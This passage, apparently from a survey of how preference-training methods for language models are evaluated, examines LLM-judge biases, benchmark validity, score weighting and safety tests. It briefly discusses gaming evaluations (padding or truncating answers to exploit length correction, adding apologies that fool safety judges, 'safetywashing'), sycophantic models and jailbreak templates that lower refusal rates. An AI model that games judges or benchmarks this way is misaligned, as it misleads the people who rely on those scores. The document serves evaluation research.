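KTO leads in only two of the five rows, by 0.1 and 0.3 points. But it is never far behind in the others, while DPO does poorly on GSM8K and CPO does poorly on MT-Bench. A developer who wanted to avoid a bad result on any of these tests could reasonably choose KTO.

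The GSM8K scores conflict with Li's. KTO beats DPO by 4.7 points here but trails it by 3.6 in his model of the same size. Training on chat data instead of mathematics, or using a different base model, could explain this. IPO also ranks inconsistently against DPO, leading by 4.5 points on GSM8K here but trailing by 2.5 in Li's 7-billion-parameter model and by 18 in Spangher and colleagues' dialogue task.

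The starting model can also determine whether preference training helps. Saeidi and colleagues trained the original Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, both with and without an SFT stage first. On MMLU, the model scored 60.9 after SFT alone, 59.1 to 59.9 after SFT and then preference training, and 62.3 to 63.1 after preference training without SFT. On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO did poorly without SFT, while KTO and CPO did almost as well as with it.

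REINFORCE's advantage over PPO is more consistent across model sizes. In Spangher and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter experiments, REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO on both tasks by at least 10 points. Wang and colleagues found the same ranking at 70 billion parameters, using the same reward model and prompts for both algorithms.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
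| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

The researchers think REINFORCE did better because it compared each answer's reward with the average of three other answers to the same prompt, while PPO relied on a learned estimate that could be biased. They also tried two versions of DPO that account for how strongly annotators preferred an answer. These two and standard DPO scored within 0.7 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and within 0.3 on Arena-Hard, so the changes to the loss made little difference to chat scores.

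REINFORCE beats PPO on every benchmark, but by very different margins. PPO achieves 68 percent of REINFORCE's gain over the starting model on MT-Bench, 29 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 10 percent on Arena-Hard. A researcher who used only MT-Bench might therefore choose either algorithm, but would see almost no reason to use PPO after testing on Arena-Hard.

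## Chat benchmarks, LLM judges and evidence from released models

All three tests on which REINFORCE outscored PPO rely on LLM judges, whose verdicts depend a good deal on tone and length as well as correctness. Preference training seems to change tone and length more easily than it changes what a model knows, so chat-preference benchmarks show larger gains from it than tests with answer keys do. Some of the evidence comes from models that other groups had already released. These models cover more training recipes than the controlled experiments do, but the causes of differences between them are harder to identify.

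### Four leaderboards

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of eight leading models on four leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench check answers against known solutions, Chatbot Arena counts visitors' votes, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge. The table shows the correlation between each pair of leaderboards.

| | LiveBench | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard |
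|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench | – | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Chatbot Arena | – | – | 0.81 |

HELM and LiveBench agree closely, and Arena-Hard agrees fairly well with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, but Arena-Hard agrees little with HELM. Eight models are too few to be sure of any one correlation. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.86 for HELM and Arena-Hard, and from 0.25 to 0.96 for Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard.

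Human votes also correlate only moderately with the two answer-key leaderboards, so part of the disagreement probably reflects what people like. The LLM judge's scores correlate even less with those leaderboards, although the difference could be chance.

### What changes a judge's verdict

To find out what the judges respond to, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

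The researchers conclude that judges put style ahead of accuracy and safety. But the models they compared ranged from GPT-4 to one with 125 million parameters. A model that can barely write a coherent paragraph will get low marks for nearly everything, which pushes up most of these correlations. The judges also didn't clearly separate the criteria. In a factor analysis of GPT-4o's verdicts, correctness and style depended almost equally on the same underlying factor, with loadings of 0.81 each. Its scores on different criteria may therefore reflect a single overall assessment.

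*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, meaning that a score for one quality partly measures another. This makes the 0.999 hard to interpret, because a high style score may reflect a correct answer.

In a more direct second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered all of their highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the vocabulary repetitive lowered the model's score by 8 percent, and introducing a factual error lowered it by 13 percent. Shortening the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent.

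These edits differed in severity. The researchers made each answer wrong by changing a single fact. In one example, they changed advice to format data consistently into advice to format it inconsistently, and left the rest of a long answer the same. For the sarcastic version, they had a language model rewrite the whole answer, with instructions to be as rude and jeering as possible. A fairer test would compare sarcastic answers with ones that were wrong throughout.

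The result for short answers is harder to dismiss, because the score fell by almost two-thirds even though the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a virtue and warned against favoring longer responses. Some of that drop may be justified, since the rewriting also removed tips and comments that a reader might have wanted.

The judges don't reward every superficial addition. When the researchers inserted references into another model's answers, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. The subject matter of the questions affected the models' ranking less than the judge's instructions and the choice of baseline model did. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from nontechnical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians.

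### Preference training or fine-tuning data

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure progress without a preference judge. It combines existing tests with known answers, and its 152,380 questions cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared three 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The models differed in their SFT data, which came from the TÜLU 2 mixture, Magpie or UltraChat.

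Each pair of numbers in the table shows the score after SFT, then after DPO. The last two columns, calculated from these scores, compare the average effect of adding DPO with the average gap between two SFT datasets.

| Measure | TÜLU 2 | Magpie | UltraChat | Average DPO effect | Average gap between SFT datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 25.5 → 24.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
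| Instruction following | 43.8 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 41.4 → 39.4 | +0.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 50.6 → 51.0 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 47.9 → 48.5 | +2.0 | 4.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 4.3 → 12.4 | 18.0 → 40.8 | 9.2 → 13.8 | +11.8 | 9.1 |

On Arena-Hard, adding DPO has a larger effect than changing the SFT data. On instruction following and safety, the SFT data has the larger effect. A researcher with only the Arena-Hard scores would recommend working on preference training, and one with only the instruction-following scores would recommend better SFT data. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because one column adds a training stage and the other swaps one dataset for another.)

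SOS-Bench and Arena-Hard also rank some models in opposite orders. The TÜLU 2 model without preference training beats the Magpie model with DPO in all three SOS-Bench categories, but scores 4.3 on Arena-Hard against 40.8. Each gap is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the result held when the models were retrained, it would be a true rank reversal.

Magpie may have scored high on Arena-Hard before DPO because its developers generated the SFT data by prompting chat models that had already been through alignment training. A model that imitates those answers can pick up a style that the chat models learned from preference training. Readers would then attribute an effect of that earlier preference training to the SFT data.

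The fall in world knowledge that Feuer and colleagues found may be a fall in reasoning rather than in stored facts. Their world knowledge category includes mathematics, coding and reasoning puzzles as well as facts, and 83 percent of its questions come from BIG-Bench Hard and a harder version of MMLU. When Ivison and colleagues applied DPO with UltraFeedback to a Llama 3 model of the same size, its MMLU score rose by 1.4 points and its reasoning score fell by 2.4.

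Their paper also reports inconsistent scores for the UltraChat model. In a separate comparison of algorithms, the model scores 4.4 instead of 9.2 on Arena-Hard before preference training, and 46.8 instead of 48.5 on safety after DPO. With those scores, DPO's average effect becomes 13.4 points on Arena-Hard and 1.4 on safety, but the overall pattern stays the same.

That separate comparison started from the UltraChat model and used five algorithms. R-DPO is a version of DPO that penalizes length.

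| Algorithm | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

IPO is best on Arena-Hard and worst on knowledge and instruction following. Across the five algorithms, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and each of those two categories is −0.9. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time. The instruction-following differences are also small for a test with only 740 questions. The knowledge differences are more reliable, at least with respect to the choice of questions.

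All five algorithms raised the Arena-Hard score by at least 6 points. Every other score changed by less than 5 points, and many fell. The evidence that preference training works at all is therefore clear only on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge.

### What released models leave uncontrolled

Feuer and colleagues trained some of their models and downloaded others, and they didn't always know what settings the other developers had used. This is the usual difficulty with released models. Suppose one model has level $a$ of a component and another has level $b$, and the rest of their training also differs. The gap between their scores is

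$$S_T(b,\text{rest}_2)-S_T(a,\text{rest}_1)=\Delta_c(a\to b;\,T)+\big[S_T(b,\text{rest}_2)-S_T(b,\text{rest}_1)\big]$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the component's effect within the first model's recipe. The bracket contains the effect of everything else that differs, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and any filtering that the developers didn't report. A controlled ablation makes the bracket zero, apart from noise. With released models, nobody knows how large it is.

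Feuer and colleagues retrained models on three public SFT datasets and compared them with other groups' versions. They describe the results as quite similar, which is fair for two of the datasets. On the third, UltraChat, their model averaged 18.5 on LiveBench and a Princeton group's averaged 14.1. On LiveBench's instruction-following questions, the scores were 43.6 and 31.4. That 12.2-point gap between two models trained on the same dataset is larger than any instruction-following gap between the three SFT datasets above, although the two comparisons use different sets of questions.

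Scores also depend on the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. One Llama 3 model averaged 22.8 on LiveBench with one template and 12.5 with another. If a benchmark doesn't use the template a model was trained with, the model's training will look less effective than it was.

Feuer and colleagues also used released models to argue that SFT on large, varied datasets beats SFT on specialized ones, even in the specialized subject. A model trained on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, scored 3.3 in mathematics, while Meta's Llama 3 Instruct scored 13.8. But Llama 3 Instruct also had preference training and a much larger fine-tuning dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effects of variety, size and preference training. Another mathematics specialist, Numina-CoT, scored 13.0, which is within the margin of error of Llama 3 Instruct's score.

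"Style Outweighs Substance" found that larger SFT datasets went with higher scores in all three SOS-Bench categories, but not on Arena-Hard. The trend was weaker but still present when the comparison included models based on Mistral 7B. These results are useful evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one team's recipe. But larger datasets also tend to cover more subjects, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if a developer doubled a dataset's size and kept the same mix of prompts.

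### Labels and verdicts from the same model

GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 judge the answers in AlpacaEval. A model trained on UltraFeedback can therefore score well on AlpacaEval partly by learning to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

Suppose the judge's score for an answer is $q+s$, where $q$ is how good the answer is for the user and $s$ is how well it fits the judge's particular taste. If the training labels came from the same judge, training raises both parts, and the measured gain is

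$$\Delta j=\Delta q+\Delta s$$

A judge with unrelated preferences would measure only $\Delta q$. Repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce $s$, because $s$ is a systematic error.

When Ivison and colleagues varied PPO's KL coefficient, the AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the lowest coefficient they plotted, where reward optimization was least constrained, but the GSM8K score fell. They suspected that the AlpacaEval 2 result came from the match between its judge and the reward model's GPT-4 labels.

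With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, the average over all the tests dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank, while with the 70-billion-parameter one it held up better and reached a higher peak at a lower coefficient. Reward-model size would therefore look more important in a study that fixed the coefficient at a low value than in one that fixed it at a high value.

Longer training had a similar effect. The researchers ran their best recipe for three passes through its 60,908 prompts instead of the usual one, testing the model along the way. AlpacaEval 2 scores improved throughout. IFEval scores were best after about 500 steps, roughly half a pass, and GSM8K scores after one full pass. MMLU scores hardly changed.

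A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would train for three passes or more, while one who tracked only IFEval would stop after half a pass. The exact IFEval peak is uncertain, because this was a single run and a test with about 540 prompts has a standard error of around 2 points. Still, training kept raising one score after two others had begun to fall. Any comparison of algorithms or reward models therefore depends partly on when the researchers stopped training.

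Length doesn't easily explain the continued rise, since AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it. Shared taste could explain it, but the answers may also really have become better for chat while the model lost some skill in arithmetic. It would help separate these explanations if people or an unrelated judge compared answers from the first and third passes.

The researchers' experiments with 14 datasets offer a rough check on whether gains on judged tests depend on training with the judge's own labels. AlpacaFarm comes in two versions, one labeled by GPT-4 and one by people. DPO raised instruction following by 2.1 points with the GPT-4 version and 0.3 with the human version. GPT-4 judges two of the three tests in that category, so shared preferences could explain the difference. However, the GPT-4 version has twice as many pairs, and a 1.8-point difference could be noise. The 2023 Chatbot Arena data,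 which people labeled, raised instruction following by 6.6 points, not far behind the 8.6 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Most of the gain on judged tests therefore doesn't seem to require labels from the judge.

### Correcting for length

The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 addresses a known bias toward longer answers. Dubois and colleagues asked several models for concise, normal or detailed answers and measured how much each model's win rate varied. The correction reduced the normalized standard deviation of the win rate from 25 percent to 10 percent.

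It also changed the leaderboard. A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 that wrote short answers gained 20 places, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Proprietary models generally rose, and the largest falls were among preference-trained open models. This suggests that some of those models' apparent progress came from writing more, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a new dataset or loss function.

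The correction works better for some models than for others. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's corrected win rate from 25.3 to 30.3, but Mixtral's barely changed, from 23.7 to 23.2. Some of Claude's increase may be legitimate, because a detailed answer can be more useful.

If a preference dataset teaches a model to include a necessary warning or a step it would have left out, the answers get both better and longer, and correcting the score for length can remove part of the real improvement. The corrected score is right for testing whether a model gains by padding its answers, but it may undervalue data that teaches completeness.

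Developers could also exploit a poorly designed length correction by having a model truncate answers that would lose anyway. The regression would then attribute those losses to length and raise the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a weak penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length.

Even a perfect length correction would leave other biases, because lists, formatting and a friendly tone can influence a judge without changing the length of an answer. The same kind of regression could control for some of these, but researchers would first have to identify and measure each one.

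### Human votes as a yardstick

One argument for LLM judges is that their rankings match people's choices. Dubois and colleagues report that length-controlled AlpacaEval has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models. If the aim is an assistant that people like, a cheap test that predicts their votes this well is valuable, and a drop in GSM8K scores may not matter.

The 0.98 comes from models that differ enormously in ability, though, while an ablation compares versions of one model. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus an unrelated bias with a standard deviation of 2 points. If human scores vary across models with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is

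$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}}\approx0.98$$

If the models share the same pretraining and human scores vary by only 1 point, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx0.45$, even though the judge is just as accurate. The judge can therefore reliably distinguish a weak model from a strong one and still be a poor guide to whether DPO or IPO produced the better version of the same model. If training raises the bias, as it may when the labels and verdicts come from the same source, even 0.45 is an overestimate.

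Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with human ratings supports a judge only if the ratings measure the right thing. They cite a review of twenty years of research on text generation, which found that many human ratings relied on vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. They also cite work showing that uncertain human labels can make a judge's correlation look better than it is. Dubois and colleagues accept that Chatbot Arena's voters may focus on surface features and miss factual errors, and they call the Arena a "silver standard".

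The same objection applies to benchmarks with answer keys. Feuer and colleagues treat higher scores for world knowledge as evidence of greater honesty, but how much a model knows doesn't determine whether it misleads people or admits what it doesn't know. Neither GSM8K nor Arena-Hard measures how useful a model is to someone asking for advice about a difficult landlord, whereas voters at least judge answers to their own questions.

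User votes are a nearly direct measure of whether people will prefer a chatbot after a change in training, and an LLM judge that tracks those votes is a reasonable substitute. The votes are only indirect evidence that the change makes a model more truthful or better at mathematics, and the judge's verdicts are even more indirect.

### Errors in the safety column

Safety scores often depend on models too. Ivison and colleagues, for example, used a toxicity classifier and a GPT-4 refusal grader. Recent work has found weaknesses in LLM judges of safety.

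In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges with pairs of answers to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, the two answers differed only by an added phrase. For example, one might begin with an apology that the chatbot couldn't respond, then give the same harmful text as the other. The two answers were equally unsafe, so a good judge would call a tie.

They also tested a more realistic case, in which the judge compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers, or reversing the order of the answers, should not have changed which model seemed safer. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favored the apology or the answer shown first.

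| Judge | Apology, identical answers | Apology, two models | Order, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The effect of an apology is much smaller when the answers differ in other ways, but at 15 points it is still larger than most of the component effects in controlled studies. Researchers can average out the effect of order by running each comparison both ways, but the effect of an apology is harder to remove because preference training may itself change how often a model apologizes. If a dataset taught models to apologize before complying, most of these judges could rate those models as safer, while Command R could rate them as less safe.

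Judges that agreed more with human labels didn't necessarily resist these tricks, and neither did larger judges. A panel of carefully chosen judges helped but didn't solve the problem. In contrast, making one model's answers longer without changing their meaning moved its win rate by less than 2.5 points with every judge. The bias toward longer answers on chat benchmarks may therefore not carry over to safety.

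These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones also have problems. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They translated questions and answers from English into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

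They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency, and 0 means consistency no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On questions about financial advice and similar matters, Cohere's Command A gave the same safety verdict 98.7 percent of the time, but its alpha was 0.09 because it called almost every answer safe.

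Judges were more consistent in recognizing refusals of violent or criminal requests, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99. Alphas ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for whether an answer to such a request was safe, and from 0.09 to 0.58 on the advice questions for the five judges with a defined value. Some of the inconsistency may come from machine translation errors. The judges also disagreed with one another in English, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe and the others did not.

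Giving the judge a clearer definition of safety may not fix this. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that departed from the usual ones. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. Giving them new facts, such as the meaning of recent slang, did raise their F1 score by an average of 0.06. But a developer whose product needs an unusual policy, such as one that treats any mention of alcohol as unsafe, can't assume that the judge will apply it. Most of these tests asked judges to classify users' requests, though the researchers report consistent results for answers.

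Judges recognize refusals fairly consistently, which is the most relevant of these results for XSTest, but a few errors can still move the score. A model that refuses 180 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 42 of the 250 harmless ones would have an F1 of 85.3, the same as the TÜLU 2 SFT model's. If the grader then mistook 20 apologetic but helpful answers to harmless prompts for refusals, the F1 would drop to 81.4. Ivison and colleagues average XSTest with ToxiGen, so the model's safety score would fall by about 2 points.

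An error of that size could account for much of the 3.6-point range in safety scores among the 12 datasets that didn't come from Chatbot Arena, but not for the drops of 24.5 and 33.7 points after training on the two that did.

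## Whether an ablation can show a general gain in alignment

Feuer and colleagues point to papers that tested their methods mainly with LLM judges but claimed in their abstracts to improve reasoning, accuracy and safety, which goes beyond what the scores show. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a social science framework with four levels: a broad concept, its precise definition, the procedure for measuring it, and the scores. An ablation compares scores, but "better aligned" is a claim about the broad concept. Researchers who average the scores from an evaluation suite and call the winner better aligned, without defining alignment, are in effect defining it by the suite and its weights.

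### Weights that decide the winner

Suppose a change of component moves the score in category $k$ by $\Delta_k$, and category $k$ has weight $w_k$. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The overall effect is

$$\Delta(w)=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

In the factorial ablation by Ivison and colleagues, PPO scored an average of 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness but 0.7 points higher on an overall score that weights six categories equally.

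Now let truthfulness have weight $w$ and let the other five categories share the rest equally. PPO's average effect on those five is +1.3 points, so

$$\Delta(w)=1.3\,(1-w)-2.5\,w$$

This is zero when $w=1.3/3.8$, or about 34 percent, and DPO leads when truthfulness has a larger weight than that. Equal weighting gives truthfulness 17 percent, but a developer of a medical information service could reasonably give it 40 percent.

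The threshold depends on the training data. The table shows it for each dataset and for the Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | PPO effect on truthfulness | Average PPO effect on the other five | Truthfulness weight above which DPO leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five datasets | −2.5 | +1.3 | 34% |
| StackExchange | −2.0 | +1.0 | 34% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 43% |
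| HH-RLHF | −2.0 | +0.4 | 18% |
| Nectar | −8.0 | +2.0 | 20% |
| UltraFeedback | +2.2 | +1.0 | None |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 | −1.8 | +1.3 | 42% |

With UltraFeedback on Llama 2, PPO trails DPO only in safety, and by so little that DPO would lead only if safety made up more than 94 percent of the overall score. With HH-RLHF, giving safety slightly more than an equal weight is enough to change which method leads.

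These thresholds are rough because they come from single training runs. The threshold would be 57 percent if PPO's true average effect on truthfulness were −1.0, and 21 percent if it were −5.0.

Weighting the categories equally is also a choice that affects the result. If each of the 11 benchmarks counted equally instead, PPO's lead would grow from 0.7 to 1.0 points. Dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation across the ten models, a common way to make tests comparable, also raises the truthfulness threshold from 34 to 48 percent.

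Researchers knew about this problem before preference training became common. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first. Some of those six were probably nearly tied, so noise may explain part of the disagreement. Dehghani and colleagues also point out that averaging favors well-rounded models over those that excel at one task, which may not be what a user needs.

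### One factor behind many benchmarks

The weights would matter much less if all the benchmarks measured the same underlying quality. Psychologists test for this with factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few hidden variables. With a single hidden factor $f$, a model's score on benchmark $k$ is

$$x_k=\lambda_k f+e_k$$

where the loading $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects the factor and $e_k$ is everything else. If a new recipe raises $f$ by $\delta$, the expected change on each benchmark is $\lambda_k\delta$. When all the loadings are positive, every score should rise, and every set of weights picks the same winner. An average would then be a reasonable summary, and adding benchmarks would make it more precise.

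Studies of finished models give this view considerable support. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variance on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75 percent of the variance, with loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one, but the factors were positively correlated and the sample was small, at 29 models.

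However, a factor can explain most of the differences between models and still miss the effects that an ablation measures. Suppose scores on a benchmark vary across models with a standard deviation of 20 points. A factor that explains 75 percent of the variance leaves a residual standard deviation of $20\sqrt{0.25}=10$ points, which is several times larger than most effects of changing a dataset or an algorithm.

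If a common factor drove the differences between the 14 DPO models that Ivison and colleagues trained from one SFT model, the models' category scores would rise and fall together. But the average correlation between pairs of categories, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.04, or 0.16 excluding the models trained on the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which have very low safety scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports corresponding averages of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two 2023 studies. Noise lowers the correlations among the 14 models, especially for factuality, where the scores hardly differ. Still, these models show little sign of a shared factor that preference data raises or lowers.

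Kearns offers a likely reason. He argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for scale, because larger models do better at almost everything. In the 2023 study with three factors, the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the study with 12 tests, parameter count explained only 25 percent of the variation in the general factor, so model size can't account for all of it. But scale also includes the amount of pretraining data, which parameter count doesn't measure. An ablation with one base model holds model size and pretraining data constant, which removes much of what produces the common factor.

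Kearns built a model in which scale influences several separate capabilities, which then determine the scores. It gave a simpler fit to the data than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws. If he's right, a high average score in a comparison of many finished models mostly indicates a large, well-trained model. It isn't evidence that small differences between preference-training recipes also lie along a single dimension.

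### Capability under another name

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, go further and claim that many alignment and safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They scored chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into a capabilities score, using the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This score captured 70.8 percent of the variance. They then oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer behavior, and calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score.

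| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
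| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench and TruthfulQA correlate with capability about as strongly as tests of reasoning do. A developer could raise both scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

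The negative correlations are a problem for any single alignment score. More capable models were more truthful on TruthfulQA but also more sycophantic. A suite with TruthfulQA but no sycophancy test would show alignment improving with capability, and the reverse choice would show it getting worse. The 11 benchmarks that Ivison and colleagues used include TruthfulQA but no test of sycophancy or jailbreaks.

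The argument is weaker for an ablation. Ren and colleagues compared different models, and they accept that a measure can be misleading across models but useful within one. Their example is the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.96 across chat models, but it may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

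TruthfulQA seems to behave similarly. In the experiment with 14 datasets, DPO on UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points while the MMLU score fell by 0.1. Across all 14 models, the correlation between truthfulness and reasoning was about −0.1, with a 95 percent interval from −0.60 to 0.46. That interval excludes values near the 0.81 that Ren and colleagues found, although they used the multiple-choice version of the test and a broader measure of capability. So the truthfulness gain doesn't look like a general gain in capability. It may still come from something other than honesty, such as a more cautious style of answer.

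Ren and colleagues object that holding the model constant is only a convention, and that researchers tend to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust leaderboards, but it doesn't undermine a study that does hold the model constant.

One way to test for a common alignment factor is to control for capability and check whether the scores still correlate. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did this for creativity. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance among 83 models in six creative domains, and for 76.8 percent after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. This result isn't conclusive, because controlling for one measure of reasoning may leave other effects of scale in place. For alignment, researchers would also have to show that the remaining factor includes resistance to sycophancy and jailbreaks, and that it appears among versions of one base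 model.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same quality agree, and for discriminant validity. It identifies limitations in safety benchmarks but warns against using these limitations to argue for less safety testing.

### Better on every dimension

Feuer and colleagues avoid weights by proposing that model A is better aligned than model B if it does better, by a statistically reliable margin, on each of the three parts of SOS-Bench: world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

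This rule gives a partial ordering, so some pairs of models can't be ranked. If A beats B on every dimension and B beats C on every dimension, then A ranks above C. But if A is safer and B knows more, neither counts as better aligned. The rule is equivalent to requiring that the same model come out ahead under every possible set of positive weights, so anyone who accepts the three dimensions should accept the resulting ranking, however they weight them.

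If a recipe must win on every dimension to count as better, a comparison will seldom show that either recipe is better. When two recipes differ at random on $K$ independent dimensions, the chance that one wins on all of them is $2^{1-K}$, which is 25 percent for three dimensions and 3 percent for six. The chance is lower still if each difference must be reliable. Even if one recipe is better on three dimensions and the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting each advantage, the chance of detecting all three is $0.8^3$, or 51 percent.

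In the SOS-Bench experiments, none of the five preference-training algorithms beat the starting model on all three dimensions. PPO beat DPO in at most five of the six categories on each of Ivison and colleagues' five datasets, though on UltraFeedback it won the other five and trailed by only 0.1 points in safety.

If differences don't have to be reliable, tiny changes can decide the result. Training on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's overall scores raised all six category scores above the SFT model's. The version with averaged aspect scores had a higher overall average than the first, 61.0 against 60.3, but its factuality score was 0.1 points below the SFT model's. Under the strict rule, the first version would count as an improvement and the second would be left undecided.

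The rule would be more practical with a tolerance, so researchers could decide in advance to ignore any loss of less than 1 point in a category. Both versions of UltraFeedback would then count as improvements, and so would replacing DPO with PPO on the better version. But choosing a tolerance for each category, such as accepting a 1-point loss in safety, is also a value judgment.

The score for each dimension also depends on weights. SOS-Bench combines 19 benchmarks into three scores and gives larger test sets more weight, so a gain on a large benchmark can hide a loss on a small one. Splitting the dimensions further would expose such losses but make verdicts even rarer. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial to assume one model can be better aligned overall.

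### Which tests stand for safety

A test can be accurate and still cover too little of the quality it is meant to measure, which researchers call a lack of content validity. The safety scores in *Tulu 3*, which average six benchmarks, are an example. The table shows three of the benchmarks and the average, before and after DPO.

| Safety test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
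| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 93.7 | 69.0 |
| Average of six | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 |

Do-Anything-Now consists of 300 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, and the score is the share that the model refuses. After DPO, this score fell by 18.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 24.7 at 70 billion, far more than the choice of prompts could explain. Scores on XSTest, which also penalizes unnecessary refusals, rose at both sizes. One explanation for both results is that DPO made the models more willing to answer in general.

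A study that measured safety with XSTest alone would find a gain from preference training, while one that used all six tests would find a loss of more than 5 points. Ivison and colleagues' suite has no jailbreak tests, so it could miss such a loss.

### Tests kept out of development

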